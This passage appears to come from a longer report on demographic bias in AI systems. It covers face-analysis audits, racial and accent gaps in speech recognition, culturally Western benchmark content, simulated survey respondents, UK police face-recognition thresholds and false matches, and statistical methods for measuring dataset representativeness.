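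This check weakens the objection about photographs but does not show that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru note that skin tone may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were scarce in the training data, which the companies had not published. The categories were also coarse, since the Fitzpatrick scale has three types for people usually seen as White and only three for everyone else. Official portraits are easy to classify, so the systems may well have made errors more often on everyday photographs.

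### The re-audit and the companies' replies

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. All three had released new versions by the time of the re-audit in August 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested these versions on the same portraits and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker women, 2017 | Error rate for darker women, 2018 |
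|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies from the first audit had cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, mainly through better results for darker-skinned women. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men barely changed because they were already close to zero. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

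IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on IBM's own replica of the benchmark, much lower than the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Both figures could be right, but the higher one applies to a customer who acts on every answer.

IBM and Microsoft implied that more varied training data had helped, but neither published enough detail to separate the effect of new data from that of new training methods. IBM also assembled a research collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose uploaders had not agreed to that use. Kairos responded publicly to the findings. Amazon, replying to a separate audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that a technology should not be outlawed just because some people might abuse it.

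The re-audit is good evidence that companies could reduce the gaps within months, but weaker evidence that publicity made them do so, because Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores for comparison and may have been improving too. The improvement may also have been partly specific to this benchmark, since *Gender Shades* gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the set of portraits and tune a product to it. Better gender classification is also little evidence of better face matching. All these scores are for software from 2017 and 2018, and IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020.

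### Speech recognition

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate. They compare a system's transcript with a human one, count the words it substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), and divide by the number of words in the human transcript ($N$):

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. The study matched 2,141 audio clips from each group by speaker age, gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average error rate of the four groups by race and gender, at 41%.

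The averages understate how often a transcript was unusable. If a word error rate above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from White speakers had unusable transcripts.

All the White speakers lived in California, while the Black speakers lived in North Carolina, Washington, D.C., and Rochester, New York. The two sets of interviews also came from different projects, so region or recording quality could explain part of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues found evidence that dialect contributes to the gap. Error rates rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a clip, and speakers in Rochester, who used the fewest, had error rates close to those of the White Californians.

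The gap was equally large for identical short phrases, which suggests that the problem lies in the part of the system that interprets sounds. Vocabulary and grammar did not explain the gap. The systems' vocabularies contained 98% to 99% of the words each group used, and publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' word sequences better than the other group's.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of speakers from one region, Washington State, reading the same word lists. The average error rate for four commercial systems was 20% for African American speakers, 23% for Mexican American speakers and 15% for White speakers. But the study had only four speakers per group and tested 2022 versions of the systems.

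#### Tests of recent speech systems

Newer systems make far fewer errors, but a gap remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on two datasets, LibriSpeech and Fair-Speech. LibriSpeech is a standard benchmark made from audiobooks, while Fair-Speech contains recordings of Americans of several ethnic groups reading the same sentences into mobile devices. The table gives word error rates for five of the models.

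| Model | LibriSpeech | Fair-Speech, White speakers | Fair-Speech, Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Speech 2B | 1.5% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1.6% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 1.6% | 4.9% | 11.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.9% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 11.0% |

On Fair-Speech, all nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. This disparity could not be predicted from LibriSpeech, where every model had an error rate between 1.5% and 3.5%. Granite-Speech 2B also fell from first on LibriSpeech to seventh on Fair-Speech, while Qwen3-ASR 0.6B rose from sixth to second. Recording conditions probably account for some of this change in ranking, because the two datasets differ in those as well as in their speakers.

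The results also show that a single measure of the gap can mislead. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but that rate was three times its rate for White speakers. An older model, wav2vec2, had a ratio of only 1.6 because its error rates were high for everyone: 26.3% for White speakers and 41.6% for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the ratio.

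Overall accuracy can improve while accuracy for one accent gets worse. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, the overall error rate fell from 16.6% for OpenAI's Whisper small to 11.0% for the much larger Whisper large-v3, but the rate for Indian-accented speech rose from 17.6% to 19.0%. About half of the larger model's errors on this accent were inserted words, often the same phrase repeated. In one case, it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

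In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain such setbacks by comparing benchmarks to regression tests, which programmers run to check that a change has not broken something that worked before. Speech developers routinely run these checks for mainstream American English but only sometimes for other accents. Of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' own reports, 12 took account of accent diversity. Even a benchmark with varied accents can miss a setback for one of them if developers report only the average. Meta's MMS, for example, reported one figure for all of Common Voice, where minority accents of English are a small part of the data.

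To see whether the gaps were closing anyway, Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against standard southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream American English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. With 16 systems, only a strong trend would count as significant, so slower progress in the other six is possible. The systems also came from eight organisations with different aims, so the results describe the field rather than any one product's history.

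Voice assistants that answer questions directly have a similar gap. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that two commercial systems, including OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, correctly answered about 94% to 95% of spoken comprehension questions for General American voices. For Mandarin-accented voices, accuracy was 5.7 points lower on gpt-realtime-2 and 4.8 points lower on the other system, nearly doubling the error rate. The voices appear to be synthetic, so the gap for real speakers could differ.

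Word error rate also excludes speakers whose language a system does not support. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole as examples. If a system produces no transcript, there is nothing to score, so the average does not include that language.

### Language-model benchmarks and Western knowledge

Developers often test language models in other languages by translating English questions, but the translated questions still require the same knowledge. *Global MMLU* (2024) examined MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. It found that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge and that progress on the benchmark depends heavily on learning Western concepts. A Swahili translation of MMLU may therefore measure how well a model answers questions about Western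 life, which is a poor guide to how well it answers the questions that Swahili speakers ask.

*Global MMLU* separates the translated test's culturally sensitive questions from the rest. Models ranked differently on the two sets, so a developer who chose a model by its score on the whole test might have chosen differently using either set alone. The researchers recommend reporting scores on both sets.

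*The Art of Asking* (2025) did this for five experimental models trained on differently prepared multilingual data, using questions in English, German and Spanish.

| Model's training prompts | Culturally neutral questions | Culturally sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 67.7% | 60.5% |
| Naturalized | 67.6% | 63.5% |
| Adapted to local culture | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| Made more difficult | 70.8% | 66.6% |
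| Mix of the last two | 68.3% | 64.2% |

The model with more difficult prompts came first on neutral questions, and the one with culturally adapted prompts came first on sensitive questions. But the margins were under 1 point, and each set had only 200 questions, so the two models are effectively tied. The lower scores on sensitive questions are also hard to interpret, because the two sets contain different questions and the sensitive ones may be harder. Even a high score on the sensitive questions would not show that a model knows much about non-Western cultures, since MMLU's cultural content is largely Western.

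*MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, took the opposite approach and removed culturally sensitive questions. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to flag them, and GPT-4o flagged many more than human experts did. Removing these questions makes scores easier to compare across languages, because a Thai speaker's test no longer requires an American background, but it also makes the scores a poor measure of local knowledge. This may be acceptable for a mathematics tutor, but a legal or medical assistant needs to be tested on local law or practice, which translated American questions don't cover.

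### Simulated survey respondents

Some companies and researchers now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. They usually give the model a short profile, such as an age, sex and region, collect many answers, and compare the totals with a human survey. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that agreement on these totals is too weak a test.

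Suppose group A is 80% of the population and group B is 20%, and a policy has the support of 60% of group A and 30% of group B. National support is then 54%. A model that gives every simulated person a 54% chance of support matches the national figure, but it is 6 points too low for group A and 24 points too high for group B. A simulation can therefore be badly wrong about every subgroup and still match the national figure, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. Errors cannot cancel when a benchmark counts wrong answers.

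A model can also match a group's average opinion while missing the disagreement within the group. If half of the group strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, the average answer is neutral, so a model that makes every member neutral still matches it. Kutzner and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this narrowing of opinion, which some researchers call flattening. They also cite evidence that models without a profile lean towards the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal people, and that agreement is weaker for populations with less training data.

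Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing the subgroups in advance and checking the average answer, the spread of answers and the relationships between answers in each. They also recommend comparing how simulated and real people respond to changes in wording or question order, since a simulated person who answers more consistently than real people is unrealistic. For a study meant to forecast behaviour, such as whether people will switch electricity tariffs, the main test should be against what members of each subgroup actually do. Simple demographic averages should serve as a baseline, because a language model that cannot predict better than they do adds nothing to the forecast. The paper proposes standards and does not test a new simulation. Four of its seven authors are affiliated with Artificial Societies, a company that took part in the research programme.

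These checks need enough human answers from each subgroup. A national poll of 1,000 people includes about 30 members of a group that makes up 3% of the population. With 30 answers, the standard error of a percentage near 50% is about 9 points, so a model could be 15 points wrong about the group and still appear consistent with the poll.

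## One matching threshold, unequal false matches in face recognition

*Gender Shades* tested software that predicts a person's gender. Police use face recognition mainly to identify people, and the most serious error in that use is a false match, in which the software suggests the wrong person. Some groups can have many more false matches than others even when police use the same software and settings for everyone.

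### From a photograph to a list of candidates

In a retrospective search, an officer has a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or doorbell. The software converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for every face in a reference database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software returns the faces with the highest scores as candidates. The police can limit the number of candidates and set a decision threshold that a score must exceed. UK forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which has about 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

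Sensitivity is the share of searches for people in the database that return the person's photograph. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate, since any candidate would be wrong. Without a threshold, every search returns candidates, so the false positive rate is 100%.

Let $M_g$ be the highest score that any wrong face gets in a search for someone from group $g$. At threshold $T$, the group's false positive rate is

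$$\text{FPR}_g(T)=P(M_g>T).$$

Suppose $M_g$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. At a threshold of 0.70, the false positive rates are 16% and 50%. At 0.80, they are 0.13% and 2.3%. Raising the threshold shrinks the gap from 34 percentage points to about 2, but increases the ratio between the groups from 3 to 17, because the threshold now falls in the tails of both curves.

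A threshold 0.05 higher for group B would equalise the false positive rates. It would also reject more of group B's true matches, unless those scored higher too. To apply it, the police would have to guess an unknown person's group from the photograph.

### The test of the Police National Database algorithm

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the database's search algorithm, made by Cognitec. The results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, dated October 2025, which the ministry published that December.

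The 401 volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, and police cadets under 18. The testers added one custody-style picture of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). They ran searches using the volunteers' other 3,513 pictures, each of which had a true match in the database. They then ran 3,914 searches without the volunteer's own custody-style picture in the database, so any match was false.

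With no threshold, the right face came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It came second in two, and the algorithm could not process the remaining picture. The algorithm was almost perfect for every group by this measure, which excludes searches for people who are not in the database. The next table includes those searches.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
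|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the high rate for Black people came almost entirely from women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women (5.3% against 3.0%), but that difference could be due to chance. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%). Because the National Physical Laboratory reported age and ethnicity separately, age differences between the ethnic groups could account for some of the ethnic gap.

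At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm produced no false positives, but it missed true matches more often for some groups than for others. Sensitivity was 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black volunteers. It was lowest for Black men, at 83%, though a different group had the most false matches at another threshold.

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. With an average of nearly ten pictures each, they account for about 590 of the searches without a true match. If those searches were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% figure would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points because a woman who resembles someone in the database in one picture tends to do so in others. About 130 independent searches would give the same standard error. The true rate for women like these could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and even 5% would be far above the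 rate for Black men or White people.

The ratio between groups is much less certain. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for White women was 0.1%, or about one search in 800. One more or fewer false match would have changed the ratio greatly.

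### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

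These percentages don't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. If the police searches had lost true matches at the same rate, at least 41 of the original 56 leads per 100 searches would have been false. But true matches probably score lower when the picture is a blurred frame from a security camera, so the police may have lost many good leads. They could have checked by following up a sample of the earlier leads.

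The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use after the reversal. But the ministry's summary reports sensitivity above 99% at the operational setting, which on the test pictures corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites police inspectors as reporting 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned a possible match. That match rate is also hard to reconcile with a strict threshold, although the count may include searches of other databases.

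Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to a government statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, heard of it only in late November 2025 and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office responded to the findings by buying a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers' pictures and the same kind of balanced database. Idemia's scores use a different scale, so its thresholds cannot be compared directly with Cognitec's. True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, while the highest-scoring wrong match in each search scored between 1,077 and 3,051, so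 any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 gives no errors for any group. The testers left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, who scored like true matches.

Gaps appear outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, sensitivity was 98% for Asian men and 90% for Black women. The table compares false positive rates at lower thresholds with Cognitec's.

| Algorithm and threshold | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
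|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Idemia, 2,010 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% |

The ethnic differences for Idemia were not statistically significant, though a test with 401 volunteers can't rule them out. Black women again had the highest rate, but the gaps between groups were much smaller than Cognitec's at a similar overall rate.

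Perfect results on this test also don't guarantee perfect results in use. The test involved about 700 million face comparisons, as many as 37 searches of the 19 million photographs in the national database. A larger database gives each person more chances to resemble someone else, so the highest scores between different people should rise, and poor pictures should lower the scores of true matches. Either effect would narrow the gap between the two ranges. The Home Office planned to test the algorithm in police work early in 2026.

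### Do officers catch the false matches?

The Home Office also replied that a match is intelligence rather than evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the result, and police must look for other evidence before acting. The police reissued their guidance on these checks, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used face recognition.

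The checks matter, but they are difficult because a false candidate has one of the most similar faces among 19 million and may well fool a person too. The laboratory tested only the algorithm. Wilding and Boffey write that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

The inspectorate's report of November 2026 found weaknesses in the checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage. Some investigators did not know that results were only intelligence, and some did too little further checking. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely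 to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. These findings weaken the argument that human review makes the algorithm's bias harmless, though they don't include the number of people affected.

### Live face recognition

Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London. At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, sensitivity was 89%. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the false positive rate was about 1 in 5,700.

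The laboratory judged the system equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. For false alerts, this is weak evidence, because there were too few to distinguish equal risk from a large disparity. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers had a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. If everyone had the same risk, there would be about a 20% chance that none of the three was White. If the risk were ten times as high for everyone else as for White people, the chance would be about 80%.

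At a threshold of 50, there were enough false alerts for the differences to become significant. The worst-affected group's rate exceeded 1 in 1,000, the suggested limit in police guidance, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable at that setting. At 61 and above, there were no false alerts. Forces using the same product can therefore get quite different results for different groups depending on the threshold they choose. Essex Police had paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

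### American tests

In much larger tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has found that false positive rates can differ between groups by a factor of 10 or 100, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026). In NIST's 2019 evaluation of 189 algorithms, false positives were generally most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

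According to CaraComp, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the system that performed best in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This larger ratio doesn't show that the gap has grown since 2019, because it compares two narrow groups defined by region, sex and age, and ratios between such groups are usually larger than ratios between whole regions. A stricter threshold can also raise the ratio while making false matches rarer for everyone, as in the bell-curve example.

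### Training data, pictures and databases

The contrast between Cognitec and Idemia is the best evidence that training matters. Both were tested with the same volunteers' pictures and near-identical databases, so Cognitec's much larger gap must come from how the companies built their algorithms. A likely cause is training data with too few faces from some groups, which would make a network worse at telling those faces apart and so raise the scores of wrong matches. NIST's results for Chinese algorithms fit this explanation, since Chinese developers presumably train on more East Asian faces. But network design and training methods could matter too, and none of these tests involved retraining an algorithm on a different mix of faces.

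A more accurate algorithm isn't necessarily fairer. Wilding and Boffey report that after an update to the national database's algorithm in 2021, Home Office tests found a seven-fold increase in correct matches, but women still had more false positives than men.

Picture quality had a clearer effect on missed matches than on false ones. In the Corsight test, sensitivity ranged from 84% in one set of videos from Oxford Street to 93% in one from Piccadilly Circus. The range across ethnic and gender groups was slightly smaller, from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men. The pictures in the database tests were mostly sharp and well posed, but the inspectors found that police had searched with blurred images and images containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny. Custody photographs can also be poor, as Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*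 describes. If a group's pictures are worse on average, police searches could produce more errors for that group than the tests did, even if the algorithm is equally accurate on good pictures of every group.

The choice of people to search for also affects who appears on the lists. A false match in a retrospective search mostly harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would come first in Cognitec's false matches if the people searched for had the same mix of groups as people arrested in 2020 to 2022. It used a threshold of 0.70 and kept the reference database balanced.

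| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. Their share is much smaller here because few of the searches are for Black women, but they are still heavily over-represented.

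The real reference database is unlikely to be balanced. If its 19 million photographs have the same mix as the arrests, it includes about 190,000 photographs of Black women, 6.4 times as many as the test database, and 2.5 million of White women, 84 times as many. Suppose that false matches come only from a person's own group, and that every 30,000 photographs carry the same risk as in the test. At Cognitec's threshold of 0.80, the false positive rates would then be

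$$1-(1-0.099)^{6.4}\approx 49\%\quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-0.001)^{84}\approx 8\%$$

for Black and White women. Both rates are far higher than in the test, but the ratio between them falls from about 100 to 6. The 49% is probably too high, because some faces attract false matches much more easily than others, and the 8% depends on that single false match in the test. The calculation does show why a gap measured on a balanced database can't simply be carried over to a real one.

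Police also partly control the size of the database. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and each of these adds a person whom a search can wrongly suggest as a match.

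## Measuring and documenting who is in a dataset

"Representative" data can mean at least three things. In a proportional dataset, each group has the same share as in the target population. In a balanced dataset, every group has the same number of cases. A dataset with good coverage has enough cases of every group to train or test a model, whatever their shares. A dataset can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the other two.

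In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace arguments over the word "representative" back to the 1890s. The statistician Anders Kiaer proposed in 1895 that a survey of part of a population could serve as an "approximate miniature" of the whole. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. In the theory that grew out of Neyman's work, survey designers must know each person's chance of selection so that they can correct for unequal chances with weights. They can then deliberately over-represent a small group and still get accurate estimates for the population.

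Makers of machine-learning datasets seldom know each person's chance of being selected, so they mostly judge whether a dataset is representative by how closely its makeup matches the population's. But no sample can match a population in every respect, because people differ in too many combinations of attributes. Calling a dataset representative therefore means little unless its makers name the population and the attributes they compared.

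### Ratios and distances

The invented table below compares three samples of 1,000 people with a population of four groups.

| | Population | Proportional sample | Balanced sample | Covering sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 800 | 250 | 850 |
| Group B | 15% | 150 | 250 | 80 |
| Group C | 4% | 40 | 250 | 35 |
| Group D | 1% | 10 | 250 | 35 |
| Distance from population shares | | 0% | 55% | 7.5% |
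| Distance from equal shares | | 55% | 0% | 60% |
| Groups with fewer than 30 people | | D | None | None |

The simplest measure is the ratio of a group's share of the sample, $q_g$, to its share of the population, $p_g$:

$$r_g=\frac{q_g}{p_g}.$$

In the covering sample, the ratio is 0.53 for group B and 3.5 for group D. The inverse of this ratio is the importance weight from the earlier city and rural example. The ratio is unreliable for small groups. A random sample of 1,000 usually contains between 4 and 16 members of group D, so the ratio could be from 0.4 to 1.6 without any selection bias.

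The distances in the table are total variation distances, which for a list of groups equal

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |q_g-p_g|.$$

This distance is the share of the sample that would have to change groups to match the comparison shares. It treats all groups alike, so it is poor at detecting problems with small ones. If the proportional sample lost all ten members of group D and gained ten of group A, its distance from the population would be 1%. Replacing ten members of group A with ten of group B would hardly matter, but it would also give a distance of 1%.

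The Kullback–Leibler divergence separates the two cases:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_g p_g\ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}.$$

It is about 0.0004 after the swap between A and B but infinite when group D is missing. Neither measure shows which group is missing, so a developer still needs the list of ratios or counts.

### Searching for missing combinations

A dataset can have many women and many people over 60 but almost no women over 60. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a way to find such gaps automatically. It defines a pattern as a combination of attribute values. A pattern can leave some attributes open, as "widowed and Hispanic" does with age and sex. A pattern's coverage is the number of people in the dataset who match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a threshold $k$.

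If a dataset has too few widowed Hispanic people, it must also have too few widowed Hispanic women, so listing both is redundant. The search therefore returns only maximal uncovered patterns, which would pass the threshold if any one condition were dropped. It also saves time by skipping any pattern more specific than one already found to be uncovered.

Asudeh and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a set of records on 6,889 criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. They used sex, four age bands, four racial categories and seven marital statuses, which give 224 full combinations, with an average of about 31 people in each. With $k$ set at 10, every value was covered on its own, but the search found 65 maximal uncovered patterns. Nineteen involved only two attributes. For example, the dataset contained two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended repeatedly.

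To see how a gap in the data affects a model, the researchers trained a decision tree to recognise repeat offenders. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women for testing and varied how many of the other 80 were in the training data. Overall accuracy was 76% every time. Accuracy for the Hispanic women was below 50% when the training data included none of them, and it rose as the researchers added more, with smaller gains after about 40. With only 20 women in the test, each error changes accuracy by 5 percentage points, so it is uncertain where the gains level off.

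Asudeh and colleagues note that 40 is close to the statistical rule of thumb of about 30 cases per group. That rule comes from the central limit theorem, which describes how the averages of random samples behave, and there is little reason to expect one number to suit every model. When the researchers removed all men of "other races" from the training data, accuracy for that group was 59%, compared with 39% for women of "other races" when they were the group removed. Coverage was zero in both cases, but the remaining records were more useful for predictions about the men.

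The method can also be used to choose whom to add. One new person can fill several gaps at once, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the profile that fills the most. For COMPAS, five profiles were enough to cover every plausible pair of values, provided that the collectors could find enough people matching each. Someone has to rule out implausible combinations, such as teenagers with graduate degrees, which would otherwise count as gaps. The number of patterns grows very quickly with the number of attributes. On a million Airbnb listings, the search took under two minutes with 17 attributes. With 35, the researchers looked only at single values and pairs, which took about 10 seconds.

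### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Calculating ratios requires known population shares, and measuring coverage requires recorded attributes. For photographs in general, neither is available. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) uses a hypothetical target population of $10^{20}$ possible images, of which a dataset of a billion would contain one in every hundred billion. The difficulty is that nobody can draw images at random from everything a camera might see. The tiny fraction is not a problem in itself, since a random poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a city.

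In 2011 the computer scientists Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed comparing datasets with each other. If several datasets were unbiased samples of the same visual world, nobody should be able to tell which one an image came from. They trained a classifier to guess, and it did much better than chance.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test on much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He trained a network to identify which of three web-sourced datasets, YFCC, CC and DataComp, an image came from, using a million images from each. The network was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing and 45.4% for 20 machine-learning researchers. As a check, they split one dataset at random into three, and accuracy on new images fell to chance.

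They also tried every set of three from six collections. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 sets. The four exceptions are the sets that include both DataComp and LAION, which draw on the same web crawl. That suggests the choice of source strongly affects a dataset.

When two datasets are the same size, a classifier that guesses which one an image came from can have an accuracy of at most $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the datasets. An accuracy of 90% on new images therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.8. But this distance includes every difference between the files, even those unrelated to what the images show.

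Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the networks' accuracy at telling datasets apart comes from image size. The datasets contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Networks could tell the datasets apart even with computer-generated patterns that showed no objects or scenes. Liu and He had tried to rule out such cues by blurring the images or adding noise, but Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that this does not remove the traces of resizing.

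Their alternative uses an existing vision model to sort images into clusters by content, then checks whether the clusters match the datasets. The match was close to chance, but this result probably understates how much the datasets differ. Suppose 60% of the images in one dataset and 40% in another show indoor scenes. Sorting the images perfectly into indoor and outdoor scenes would identify the dataset only 60% of the time, when chance is 50%. Yet that difference could matter for a robot that works outdoors. A rarer difference, such as whose weddings appear, would barely affect the clusters.

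Liu and He have more direct evidence that the differences affect learning. A model trained on any one of the six collections did better on new images from that collection than models trained on the others, although image size may also contribute. Training on an equal mix of all six, with the total number of images unchanged, gave the best average result.

Neither version of the test can show which dataset is closer to the target population. A classifier may be unable to tell apart two collections that both lack pictures of Somali kitchens. A developer would learn more by comparing the training data with a sample from the place of use, such as a hospital's own recent scans. If a classifier easily separates the two, the developer should find out why, though the cause may be a harmless scanner setting.

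### When nobody recorded the groups

Most text and image datasets do not record people's ethnicity, age or gender, so developers have to ask them, have annotators guess, or infer these traits with software.

American lenders and regulators often infer ethnicity from surnames and addresses, using census figures for how people with each surname, and in each neighbourhood, describe themselves. If such a method has sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$ for a group whose true share is $p$, the measured share will be

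$$\hat p=s\,p+f(1-p).$$

Suppose a group makes up 5% of a dataset, and the labelling process gives the group's label to 90% of its members ($s$) and 5% of everyone else ($f$). The group's measured share is then 9.25%, and about half of the people given the label do not belong to the group. These errors also make gaps in performance look smaller. If a model errs on 20% of the group and 5% of everyone else, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, its measured error rates will be about 12% and 5%, a gap of 7 points instead of the true 15.

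Solving the formula for $p$ corrects the share:

$$p=\frac{\hat p-f}{s-f}.$$

This requires good estimates of $s$ and $f$, which means asking some people from the same population. Estimates taken from elsewhere can be badly wrong, as the unreliable dialect labels for C4 suggest.

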